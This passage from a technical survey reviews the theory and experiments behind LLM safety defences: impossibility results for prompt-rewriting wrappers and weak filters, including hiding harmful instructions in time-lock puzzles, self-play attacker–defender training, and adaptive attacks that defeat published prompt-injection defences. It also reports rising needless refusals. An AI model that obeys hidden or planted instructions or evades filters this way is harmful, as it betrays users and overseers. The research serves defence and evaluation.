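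Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose *policy regret* instead. It compares the learner with a fixed action used from the start, and lets the adversary react to that action too. If fₜ is the loss in round t and X₁, …, Xₜ are the learner's actions so far, then over T rounds

policy regret = E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

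They prove that for every learning algorithm, some adaptive adversary causes policy regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, suppose a defender chooses between two filters, A and B, in each round, and starts with A at least half the time. The adversary does nothing in the first round. If the defender started with A, the adversary makes it lose 1 in every later round, whichever filter it uses. Otherwise, the defender loses nothing. Over 1,000 rounds, the expected loss is at least 499.5, while a defender that always used B would lose nothing. Ordinary regret is zero here, because switching filters in any round would not have changed that round's loss.

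A password leaked in the first conversation can have this effect, because improving the filter later can't make the password secret again. A learning defence is a fixed rule with a long memory, so the theorem also means that no single rule can stay close to the best constant choice against every adaptive attacker.

Learning is possible if the adversary reacts only to the last m actions. The learner repeats each action for a block of more than m rounds, then uses the block's average loss to choose the next action. Earlier blocks can then affect only the first m rounds of a new block. If an algorithm's ordinary regret grows like √T over T rounds, this method gives policy regret that grows like T to the power 2/3. For a million rounds that is about 10,000, or an average of 0.01 per round, ignoring constant factors. An attacker who keeps a working jailbreak and reuses it months later is not reacting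 only to the last m actions, so doesn't meet the condition.

Conversations with several turns are harder still. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) studies a learner that sees the opponent's actions but not its policy. The learner's regret is how much less it earns than the best fixed policy that depends only on the state and turn number. In some games with only a few states and actions, regret over K conversations of H turns is at least on the order of the smaller of K and 2ᴴ. With 30 turns, 2ᴴ is about a billion, so the learner can keep losing a roughly constant amount per conversation for hundreds of millions of conversations.

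The opponent in this proof never changes its policy. Because it remembers the whole conversation, its moves can reproduce what a player would observe in any POMDP, and some POMDPs take exponentially many attempts to learn. Liu and colleagues prove almost the same bound for an opponent that picks at random from H simple policies before each conversation. Earlier hardness results covered only computing time or restricted kinds of algorithm.

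If the opponent reveals its policy after each conversation, regret grows only like √K, but real attackers have no reason to reveal theirs. Even then, achieving low regret is computationally hard in general, including when the learner knows the game and the opponent's policies come from a small, known set. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) also achieves policy regret of order √T, but only by restricting how the adversary responds to the learner, and some steps of its algorithms are computationally inefficient.

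These results are about doing as well as a defence designed for the attackers who actually turn up. That is a more ambitious goal than the guarantee of a minimax defence, which still holds. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Playing each move a third of the time averages 0 against anyone, but a learner could win far more against an opponent who plays rock for half the games and then switches to paper. Other algorithms can learn to average close to the game's value against any opponent without trying to exploit that opponent's mistakes.

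A change of judge is easier to handle than a change of attacker. Liu and colleagues report that when the rewards change between conversations but the probabilities of moving between states stay fixed, several known algorithms have regret that grows more slowly than K. For a chatbot, those probabilities depend on how users respond to its replies, so the result applies only if attackers don't change their behaviour to suit the new judge.

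## Impossibility proofs for defences that stay useful

A defence that refuses every prompt is perfectly safe, so a proof that perfect safety is impossible can only cover defences that are also somewhat useful. One such proof assumes that the defence treats similar prompts similarly, and another assumes that the defender's filters have much less computing power than the model they guard.

### The Defense Trilemma

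*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies a "wrapper", a program that can rewrite each prompt before the model reads it.

- The prompt space X is a set of prompts with a notion of closeness. It is connected, meaning that it doesn't fall into separate pieces.
- The alignment deviation f(x) measures how badly the model behaves when it receives prompt x. It changes continuously with x.
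- The threshold τ separates safe prompts, with f(x) < τ, from unsafe ones, with f(x) > τ. Both kinds exist.
- The defence D turns each prompt x into a prompt D(x).

A developer might want D to be continuous, utility-preserving and complete, but Bhatt and colleagues prove that no defence has all three properties. Continuous means that similar prompts get similar rewrites. Utility-preserving here means that D(x) = x for every safe prompt. Complete means that f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt.

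1. The set of prompts that D leaves unchanged contains every safe prompt. Because D is continuous, the set also contains every prompt that safe prompts approach as a limit. (This step needs a mild technical condition, that any two prompts have non-overlapping neighbourhoods.)
2. Some limit of safe prompts is not itself safe. Otherwise the safe prompts would form a separate piece of X, which is impossible in a connected space.
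3. Call such a limit z. Since f is continuous, f(z) can't be above τ, and since z isn't safe, f(z) can't be below τ. So f(z) = τ, and by step 1 the defence leaves z unchanged.

For example, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, f(x) = x, and τ = 0.5. The defence leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave 0.5 unchanged.

Bhatt and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. How well the theorems' assumptions fit a chatbot is still an open question.

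### Several turns and random rewriting

Theorem 9.1 applies this proof to every turn of a conversation. The score and the defence may depend on everything said so far. If safe and unsafe prompts both exist at a given turn, some prompt lies exactly at the threshold and the defence leaves it unchanged.

The proof doesn't depend on the attacker's ability to adapt. The theorem also doesn't show that several threshold prompts add up to a harmful conversation. To cover a mosaic attack, each turn's score would have to account for earlier turns, and even then the theorem would guarantee only that a prompt at the threshold exists.

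Theorem 9.2 extends the result to defences that rewrite prompts at random. It replaces f(D(x)) with its average over rewrites, and assumes that this average is continuous and equals f(x) for safe prompts. Some threshold prompt then still has an average score of exactly τ. If that prompt's score varies between rewrites, it must sometimes be above τ.

As in the single-exchange games earlier, a defence can keep the average score safe and still let unsafe prompts through. In the number example, suppose the defence replaces any prompt x above 0.5 by the harmless prompt 0 with probability 2(x − 0.5), and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The average score after rewriting never exceeds 0.5, but the unsafe prompt 0.6 passes unchanged 80% of the time.

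### Text is discrete and refusals can be abrupt

A user can't send a prompt halfway between two sentences. On a finite set of separate prompts, every function is continuous and the space isn't connected, so the main theorem doesn't apply. Bhatt and colleagues respond to this in two ways.

First, they show that any finite set of measured scores extends to a continuous function on a connected space, where the theorem does apply. But the threshold point may then lie between real prompts, where no attacker can reach it.

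Their second response is a separate theorem for finite sets. A defence that preserves utility and is complete must send two different prompts to the same rewrite, because it turns an unsafe prompt u into some safe prompt D(u) and leaves D(u) itself unchanged. This is a weak restriction, since a defence that replaces every unsafe prompt with one fixed safe prompt meets both conditions. However, nothing after the wrapper can distinguish an attacker from an honest user, so any attack detection has to happen before the rewriting.

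Refusal causes a similar difficulty for the main theorem. Bhatt and colleagues give the counterexample of a filter that passes every prompt below 0.5 and replaces all others with 0. This filter preserves utility and is complete, but it is discontinuous at 0.5. They also say their results don't cover blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, filters on the model's output, human review or safety training.

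*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) offers a related argument about the model itself. It requires one setting of the model's parameters to match one function exactly on a region of harmful prompts and a different function exactly on a region of benign ones. It assumes these functions are analytic, a very strong form of smoothness under which two functions that agree on a small open region agree on the whole connected space around it, so the two requirements contradict each other. But the contradiction depends on the matches being exact. Polynomials are analytic, and they can come as close as we like to two different continuous targets on two separate closed, bounded regions.

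### What happens above the threshold

The prompt z is exactly at the threshold. In the number example, a defence can rewrite every prompt above 0.5 as 0.5. This defence is continuous, leaves safe prompts unchanged and never lets the score exceed 0.5. It is incomplete only because completeness requires a score strictly below 0.5. If real harm starts at 0.6, the defence prevents all of it, though it also rewrites harmless prompts between 0.5 and 0.6. Bhatt and colleagues accept this point and advise developers to set the threshold where the model's behaviour is still benign.

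They also prove two results about prompts near z. Suppose that f changes by at most L per unit of distance and that D stretches distances by at most a factor of K. Then a prompt at distance δ from z still scores at least τ − LKδ after rewriting. With L = K = 1 and δ = 0.02, the defence can't bring that prompt's score below 0.48. A score of 0.48 is still safe, so this result limits the safety margin but doesn't show any harm.

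The other result does concern unsafe prompts. The defence moves a prompt at distance δ from z by at most (K + 1)δ. Let ℓ be the most that the score changes per unit of distance along the defence's own moves. The defence can then lower the score by at most ℓ(K + 1)δ, so a prompt stays unsafe if

f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1)δ.

With K = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.1, for instance, a prompt that scores 0.75 still scores at least 0.55.

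Whether any such prompt exists depends on the defence. K is at least 1 because the defence leaves safe prompts unchanged, so the score must rise away from z more than twice as fast as it changes along the defence's moves. A defence that moves prompts in the direction where the score falls fastest can avoid this condition, as the one that rewrites everything above 0.5 as 0.5 does.

The experiments show how much the direction matters. Bhatt and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 Turbo on prompts that varied in how indirectly they asked for something unsafe and how much they appealed to authority. The results filled 82 cells of a grid, 66 of them unsafe. They then simulated defences by moving points on the grid. A defence that moved points almost at right angles to the direction of fastest improvement left 68 cells unsafe on a smoothed version of the grid, including all three that the theorem predicted.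 A defence that could move points up to eight steps towards safety left none, but it wasn't continuous.

The shape of the unsafe region can make the problem much worse than these theorems require. Suppose the prompts form a disc and the unsafe ones are a round patch in the middle, surrounded by safe prompts. A continuous defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged also leaves the rim of the patch unchanged. The no-retraction theorem in topology shows that a whole disc cannot be pushed continuously onto its rim while the rim stays in place. If the rewrites missed even one point of the patch, we could push them all away from that point and onto the rim, which would give a map the theorem rules out. So every unsafe prompt, including the worst, is still the rewrite of some prompt the attacker can send. A discontinuous defence can avoid this problem too.

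### Filters that are weaker than the model

A filter whose output changes abruptly at a threshold has to determine which side of it each prompt falls on. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this can take more computing power than the filter has.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve, even with many processors working in parallel. The maker multiplies two large primes to get n and picks a number r. The solution is the remainder after squaring r repeatedly, t times in all, and dividing by n. For example, suppose n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can replace that exponent with its remainder on division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, and get 2⁴ = 16. Anyone else has to square ten times.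 With large primes and a large t, the shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

The attacker uses the solution to a puzzle to encrypt a harmful instruction. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction look like random bits, so the attacker can use them in place of the random choices that would normally produce an innocent prompt. The model recovers those bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't reliably distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one.

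The theorem has three main assumptions.

- The filter is much faster than the model. If the model can take about t steps, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than about t^ε steps, for some unspecified constant ε between 0 and 1. If ε were 1/2, a model that took 10¹² steps would defeat filters limited to under a million. A filter with a tenth of the model's computing power falls outside the theorem.
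- Innocent prompts are varied enough to hide the message, and the filter has to accept most of them.
- The model is one that decodes and obeys hidden instructions. Ball and colleagues construct such a model from any ordinary one and acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived.

The result therefore rules out a single method of building fast filters that works for every model, but it doesn't show that any released model has this weakness. It also doesn't limit a defender whose model can refuse an instruction after decoding it. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come partly from inside the model. They ask why a developer with a filter as powerful as the model, which might also recognise the attack, would still need the untrusted model.

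The argument also extends to filters that rewrite prompts, provided that suitable watermarks survive the rewriting. A theorem about output filters covers even filters with more computing power than the model, but its proof constructs both the model and the definition of harm. Under that definition, an output is harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle with a harmful solution. The theorem shows that some judges of harm cannot be imitated efficiently, but it doesn't show that this is true for ordinary harms.

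### The 2026 advances in cryptography and complexity

*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. Ball and colleagues don't assume this hypothesis. The new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any exponential, but it can still be far too long to be useful. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps would need about 10³⁰ steps for 10,000 variables. The refutation also doesn't show that P = NP, so the NP-hardness results in earlier sections are still evidence that those problems are intractable.

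In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they didn't name the algorithms. The proof of the main theorem uses a time-lock puzzle, which depends on nobody being able to factor n quickly. A filter that could do so would have the attacker's shortcut. A fast factoring method would therefore break the proof, but it is unclear from the announcement whether anyone has found one.

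A replacement might come from lattices, the mathematical structures behind several newer encryption standards. Other researchers have built time-lock puzzles from a lattice problem, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with those puzzles. In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain structured lattices. Goldwasser, who co-authored the filtering paper, writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten today's systems and does not weaken unstructured lattices. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they announced in December are unrelated to this work.

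Other versions of the theorem don't need time-lock puzzles, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) are enough to defeat every polynomial-time filter. If the attacker knows only the model's public key, the proof needs public-key encryption, which doesn't have to rely on factoring. If the model and the attacker share a random key as long as the message, they can hide one harmful prompt without any unproved assumption, so advances in computing can't undo this result.

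### No optimum or a poor optimum

These results about wrappers and filters show that every defence of a certain kind is imperfect, but one of those defences could still be minimax-optimal. In the number example, every continuous defence that preserves utility has a worst-case score of at least 0.5, and the one that rewrites everything above 0.5 as 0.5 achieves exactly that. In the disc example, every such defence has the same worst case as no defence at all, so leaving every prompt alone is minimax-optimal even though it offers no protection.

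Limits on computing don't remove the optimum either. A developer limited to filters of at most one gigabyte has a finite number of programs to choose from, so at least one has the best worst-case result. But that result may be poor. Suppose a filter must accept at least 99% of innocent prompts, and its acceptance rates for innocent prompts and disguised attacks can differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. It then accepts at least 98.9% of disguised attacks, so refusing 1% of prompts at random is almost the best it can do. Backward induction may find a perfect defence in the same game, but one that takes too long to run.

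An optimal defence may not exist when replies have no maximum length. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that can produce any finite text and a guard that reads each output and either blocks or passes it. They prove that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids. No algorithm can make that decision for a policy that forbids exactly the programs that would take a harmful action when run.

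Under such a policy, any guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. If it wrongly blocked only finitely many, listing them as exceptions would produce a guard that blocks exactly the forbidden outputs, which no algorithm can do. Adding any one of them as an exception still gives a slightly better guard that is just as safe, so no guard of this kind is the best. However, for any probability distribution over outputs and any positive limit, some safe guard blocks permitted outputs with a probability below that limit.

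With a maximum length, there are only finitely many possible outputs, so a perfect guard exists, even if only as an enormous list. Amer and colleagues add that no single algorithm can produce this guard for every maximum length. For an AI agent that runs programs, they suggest a monitor that checks each action just before it happens. If the developer can list the harmful actions and the monitor can see and stop every action, it can block exactly the harmful ones without predicting what the program will do.

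## Training experiments in which attacker and defender learn together

A monitor with a complete list of harmful actions needs no training, but most chatbots have no such list, so developers train them on examples of attacks. In *self-play* training, an attacking model keeps writing new attacks as the defender improves. Each model trains against an opponent that stays fixed or changes slowly, so it faces a one-player problem, and the developer hopes that the two will settle near an equilibrium.

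### Self-play step by step

The details vary, but a typical training run works as follows.

1. The developer starts with two language models, or with one model that plays both roles.
2. A program gives the attacker a goal, such as a forbidden request to disguise. Often half the goals are harmless requests that the attacker tries to get refused.
3. The attacker writes a message and the defender replies. In multi-turn versions, the attacker reads the reply and writes again.
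4. A judge scores the outcome for each side. The judge is usually another model, or a program that checks what the defender did.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes each side more likely to repeat whatever scored well for it.
6. The updated models play again.

Researchers disagree about how much of a model the attacker and defender should share. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* uses a single network for both roles in its Self-RedTeam method. *MAGIC* uses two networks, on the grounds that opposite goals would pull shared parameters in conflicting directions, and trains them in turn, freezing one while the other learns. La Malfa and colleagues freeze the original model and train a small add-on, called an adapter, for each role.

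If neither side could improve further, the pair would be at an equilibrium, and the theorems about single exchanges would apply to the defender. But a run can also stop improving because the learning algorithm fails to find improvements that exist.

### Measuring how close a defence is to minimax

The *exploitability* of a defence D is the amount by which its worst-case result falls short of the game's value v:

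exploitability of D = v − min over A of E(D, A)

The exploitability of a defence D is zero exactly when D is minimax-optimal. The safety game of La Malfa and colleagues has a value of 0, so D's exploitability in that game is the success rate of the best attack on it.

The small game with defences T and B shows why testing against one attacker is not enough to measure exploitability. A defender that plays T half the time has an expected payoff of 1 against attack L, twice the game's value of 1/2. Its expected payoff against attack R is 0, so its exploitability is 1/2. A developer who tested it only against L would conclude that it does better than any defence can guarantee.

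The natural way to test a trained defender is to freeze it and train a new attacker against it, preferably several times from different starting points. The new attacker's success rate is only a lower bound on the best attack's success rate, but a safety guarantee requires an upper bound.

Low exploitability doesn't show that an optimal defence exists. In the Big Match, the defender can make its exploitability arbitrarily small but never zero.

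Zhang and colleagues came closest to the fresh-attacker test in their work on CoER, where they kept training an attacker against the frozen final defender. The main results for Self-RedTeam and MAGIC come from existing benchmarks and attack methods. La Malfa and colleagues got their main results with an untrained attacker, and OpenAI used an attacker trained against earlier models. These experiments can show that a defence improved against the attackers the researchers tried, but they don't bound its worst-case performance.

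### Why the latest opponent is not enough

In 2023, Ma and colleagues had already proposed a red-teaming game to reduce exploitability. They were reacting to automated red-teaming methods that trained one attacker against one fixed model and produced repetitive attacks. In one of their examples, 54.7% of such an attacker's messages asked about stealing and another 23.1% about killing someone.

The stated reason for training each new model against a mixture of old ones is the "spinning top" hypothesis, which describes games as shaped like a top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of ways strategies of similar skill can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The top is widest in the middle, so a moderately skilled learner that faces only one opponent at a time can keep cycling through strategies without improving.

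The T and B game has such a circle. Suppose the defender starts by playing T, and each side then always switches to the best reply to the other's latest choice.

- The attacker switches to R, which leaves the defender with −1.
- The defender switches to B and gets 1.
- The attacker switches to L, which cuts the defender's payoff to 0.
- The defender switches back to T and gets 2, and the attacker returns to R.

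Each switch helps the player who makes it, but after four switches both players are back where they started. A language model can cycle in the same way if learning to stop a new attack makes it forget how to stop an old one.

A classic remedy is *fictitious play*, in which each side replies to the average of the other's past choices. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in finite zero-sum games, the frequencies of these choices approach an equilibrium. Here the defender eventually plays T about a quarter of the time and B about three quarters. The near-optimal defence is this mixture of all its past choices, since its latest choice is still either T or B alone.

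This matters for a developer who has to pick one version of a model to release. In the cycle above, the defender gets its highest score, 2, by playing T against L, but T also has the worst guarantee of any defence, −1. Zhang and colleagues selected their co-trained defender by its highest reward during training. A neural network can resist many attacks at once, so their defender needn't be as one-sided as T, but its training reward doesn't show whether it is.

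Zhang and colleagues include past opponents in training. Of the tasks with an attack, 40% pair the current attacker with the current defender, 25% pair the current defender with a past attacker, 25% pair the current attacker with a past defender, and 10% use fixed attack templates. The past attackers are meant to keep the defender from forgetting, and the past defenders are meant to give the attacker more varied behaviour to work against. To test whether including past opponents helped, they trained versions with different opponents and compared them before any further training.

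| Past opponents used | Attacks that beat the defender | Tasks the defender completed safely | Trained attacker's success against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 51.7% | 57.4% |
| Past attackers only | 28.0% | 52.1% | 58.2% |
| Past defenders only | 27.5% | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| Both | 26.4% | 54.1% | 65.7% |

Using both gave the best results on every measure. But the defender benefited by only 25 fewer successful attacks in 1,187 cases, and each version had only one training run, so some of that benefit may be due to chance. The attacker gained more, mainly from training against past defenders.

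In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained an attacking model against many defenders at once. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, but with many defenders it learned to probe each one for its weaknesses.

They also matched attackers from each stage of one run against defenders from every stage. Later attackers were almost always better against all the defenders, so the attacker wasn't cycling through the same strategies on that task. *MAGIC* reports a similar comparison on 320 harmful requests, in which the attacker improved early on and then made less and less progress. *MAGIC* interprets this as the game reaching an equilibrium. The same pattern would appear if the attacker had stopped finding new attacks, and *MAGIC* acknowledges that its attacker's exploration depends heavily on the attacker's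 initial training and capacity.

### Chatbots trained against their own attacks

Self-RedTeam starts from 26,000 requests, half of them harmful, which the model rewrites in its role as attacker. In both roles, the model reasons privately before it writes. A separate model, WildGuard, classifies whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the defender refused. The researchers trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and included training on ordinary conversation to preserve their general ability.

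Self-play reduced the success rate of disguised harmful prompts against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 16.9% to 8.0%. The rate was 12.2% for a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks with the same conversation practice. Self-play also kept the attacks more varied. No tactic made up more than 30% of attacks under self-play, whereas an attacker trained against a frozen defender used a single tactic 86.3% of the time.

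The conversation practice made the model more useful but less safe. Without it, self-play cut the attack success rate further, to 5.4%, but the model's win rate against GPT-4o on ordinary instructions dropped from 36.9% to 21.0%. The win rate was 38.1% when training included the conversation practice.

*MAGIC* first teaches its attacker 20 ways of rewriting a request, because an ordinary chat model often refuses to write attacks. The attacker and defender then take turns learning from 30,000 requests, half of them harmful. The table compares the two methods on disguised single prompts from WildGuardTest and on X-Teaming, an automated attack that plans a multi-turn conversation.

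| Method and model | Success of single-prompt attacks, before and after | Success of multi-turn attacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-3B | 36.5% → 24.5% | 88% → 62% |
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-7B | 30.3% → 17.9% | 88% → 80% |
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-14B | 16.9% → 8.0% | 76% → 66% |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5% → 2.3% | 94.9% → 85.4% |

The same untrained 7-billion-parameter model starts at 30.3% in one paper and 36.5% in the other because the papers used different judges. Within each paper, the columns differ clearly. Training that stopped nearly all attacks in one single-prompt set still left the model vulnerable on most requests when the attacker had several turns.

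This is partly because MAGIC's multi-turn test counts an attack on a request as successful if any of ten strategies works. The share of individual attempts that succeeded fell from 50.7% to 43.0%, which is still far too high to protect a request against ten attempts.

The fall to 2.3% may also overstate the defence's improvement, because Qwen3Guard both judged this test and supplied the training reward, and a defender can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes. With GPT-4o as the judge and a different set of harmful requests, the success rate of undisguised requests fell from 25.6% to 13.4%, and that of the strongest automated attack fell from 75.0% to 54.7%.

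In a comparison reported in MAGIC, an attacker that kept learning helped to produce a more useful defender but not a safer one. When the researchers froze the attacker and trained only the defender, 12.7% of disguised prompts from another benchmark, WildJailbreak, succeeded, compared with 19.8% when both learned. But the defender trained against the frozen attacker answered only 81.2% of the harmless prompts in a test of needless refusals, compared with 94.5% for the defender whose attacker kept learning.

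La Malfa and colleagues trained directly on multi-turn mosaic attacks. They collected 915 harmful requests, wrote 1,000 harmless ones, and set aside 100 of each for testing. A judge scored both the finished conversation and the progress towards harm at each turn, so that the attacker could learn from partial success. The table shows the results on the 100 harmful test requests.

| Model | Neither side trained | Trained attacker, original defender | Original attacker, trained defender |
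|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.0% | 29.0% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.0% | 74.3% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.5% | 17.3% | 4.6% |

The last column shows how the trained defender performs against an untrained attacker, so it doesn't measure exploitability. Training raised the attacker's success rate against the original Qwen model from 17.0% to 29.0%, and the best attack on the trained defender may also succeed much more often than 7.7% of the time.

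The trained defenders also refused more harmless requests in several tests. On those from WildJailbreak, the refusal rate rose from 1.4% to 6.7% for Qwen and from 0.1% to 10.6% for Gemma. Some of the drop in harm may therefore come from refusing more often rather than from recognising attacks better.

Averages can also hide a weak spot. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the attack success rate against Qwen fell from 22.4% to 7.1% overall after training, but for requests about drugs it rose from 6% to 18%.

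### Training a critic and leaving the model alone

Belaire and colleagues also tried their defence, in which trained critics choose among a model's replies, on GPT-5.4-mini, which is available only through a paid service. They had trained the critics on Zephyr-7B, a small open model.

| Version of GPT-5.4-mini | Medical requests: attacks resisted | Medical requests: harmless goals completed | General requests: attacks resisted | General requests: harmless goals completed |
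|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 45.9% | 99.0% | 48.3% | 98.0% |
| With extra reasoning | 50.0% | 99.4% | 50.8% | 97.9% |
| With the ordinary critic | 58.1% | 96.0% | 61.3% | 98.5% |
| With the cautious critic | 75.5% | 96.2% | 71.3% | 98.5% |

The cautious critic, which also compares each guess with the worst one sampled, resisted attacks clearly better than the ordinary critic, but it completed slightly fewer of the harmless medical goals than the model alone.

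The attacker is a language model instructed to start vaguely and escalate over the conversation. It never learns, so this isn't self-play. It responds to the defender's replies, so the experiment tests adaptation within a conversation, but not what an attacker could achieve after studying the critics. Even without learning, it succeeded in about a quarter of the medical conversations.

### Agents that read untrusted text

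Self-play has produced its lowest attack success rates against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red to write these attacks, with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning stage of its main models. GPT-Red can try an attack on the defender, read the result and revise the attack, but only the final version counts. Training rewards the defenders for resisting the attack and finishing their original task.

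OpenAI's project summary, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports a test on scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1, an older model, in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. How well GPT-5.6 resists attack depends greatly on the test.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeed |
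|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, written into the user's or developer's message | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in the competition scenarios, with a chance to try out its attacks | Under 4% |
| Strong attacks and types of task that OpenAI kept out of training | From 11% to almost 50% |

The first figure comes from OpenAI's summary and the other two from Wallace and colleagues. They warn that errors and ambiguities in the tests make a perfect score impossible, so the last row somewhat overstates the real failure rate. Even so, the first and last rows differ so much that quoting the 0.05% figure alone is misleading.

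GPT-Red had finished training before it supplied attacks for GPT-5.6. It could revise an attack after GPT-5.6 responded, but it had learned its methods against models up to GPT-5.5. The low success rates therefore show that GPT-5.6 defends well against this attacker, but a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do better. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-Red had relatively little training on multi-turn attacks. It mostly adapts between trial runs and then plants a single piece of text.

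CoER lets the attacker adapt during the task. Zhang and colleagues built tasks in seven areas, including banking, travel and shopping, where the attacker can plant text at several points and see what the agent did in between. Against the untrained agent, a trained attacker succeeded in 38.8% of cases when it saw the agent's actions and its own earlier attempts, compared with 29.6% when it saw neither.

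Both sides start from the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, and learn in three stages. First, the attacker imitates successful attacks by stronger models. Then the two sides train against each other. In the last stage, called supervised refinement, two stronger models carry out tasks while CoER's trained attackers try to mislead them, and the defender learns to imitate 5,760 runs in which the stronger models completed the task safely.

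| Defender | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Trained on fixed attacks only | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| After co-training | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| After supervised refinement | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Self-play accounts for less than 16 percentage points of the total fall of about 41, and refinement for almost 26. Refinement depends on self-play, however, for both its starting defender and the attackers used to collect the examples. Zhang and colleagues varied the defender and the attackers separately, using the same number of examples each time.

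| Defender at the start of refinement | Examples collected under fixed attacks | Examples collected under trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Co-trained | 9.0% | 0.25% |

Co-training and refinement both helped, and the best result needed both. Still, a defender without co-training that imitated examples collected under fixed attacks did better than the co-trained defender without refinement (15.0% against 25.8%). The stronger models that supplied examples were already hard to fool. One of them, GLM-5.2, provided 4,662 examples, and the attacker used in the main test beat it only 0.42% of the time. Much of the final robustness may therefore have come from imitating a model that was already robust.

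### Attacking the finished CoER defender

Zhang and colleagues also tested the final defender by freezing it and letting an attacker from the co-training stage keep learning. The attacker's success rate rose from 0.36% to a peak of 0.59% (seven successful attacks), then fell below its starting point.

This is good evidence against one way of improving the attack, but the attacker had already trained alongside earlier versions of the defender, and related attackers had supplied the attacks used in refinement. It also had very few successes to learn from. An attacker that succeeds 0.36% of the time has a 63% chance of no successes in 128 attempts. A flat learning curve may therefore mean that no better attack exists, or only that the attacker never found one to learn from.

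More attempts exposed further weaknesses. When four saved attackers each tried every case twice, the share of cases with at least one successful attack rose from 0.25% after the first attempt to 4.97% after all eight.

GPT-5.4, an attacker from outside the training run, did better still. On AgentLAB, a separate benchmark for attacks on AI agents, it wrote the malicious text and could revise it once if the first version failed. It succeeded in 14.1% of 949 cases against the final defender, compared with 15.8% against the co-trained defender before refinement. Refinement therefore made little difference on AgentLAB, although it had almost eliminated successful attacks in the researchers' own test.

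The AgentLAB cases use different attack goals, so the choice of attacker doesn't explain the whole difference. But an agent that refused every task would have prevented all these attacks, so the final defender's exploitability on these cases, measured by safety alone, is at least about 14%. This bound comes from only two tries by a model with no special training against this defender.

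## Tests of released defences against adaptive attackers

Researchers who publish a defence usually test it on existing attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead designed attacks for each of twelve recent defences. Every attack was a loop that proposed text, measured how the defended model reacted and used the result to improve the next proposal. A model trained by reinforcement learning ran the loop in some tests, and an evolutionary search ran it in others. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

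| Defence | How it works | Success rate of an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after any untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a standing instruction tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 100% |
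| MetaSecAlign | Does the same for models that use tools | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests each input with a task that contains a secret | 100% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Ready-made attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The rows of the table come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

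The filters failed partly because many successful attacks looked like ordinary business text. A filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many harmless messages. MELON relies on the attacker not knowing part of its design, but the search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge.

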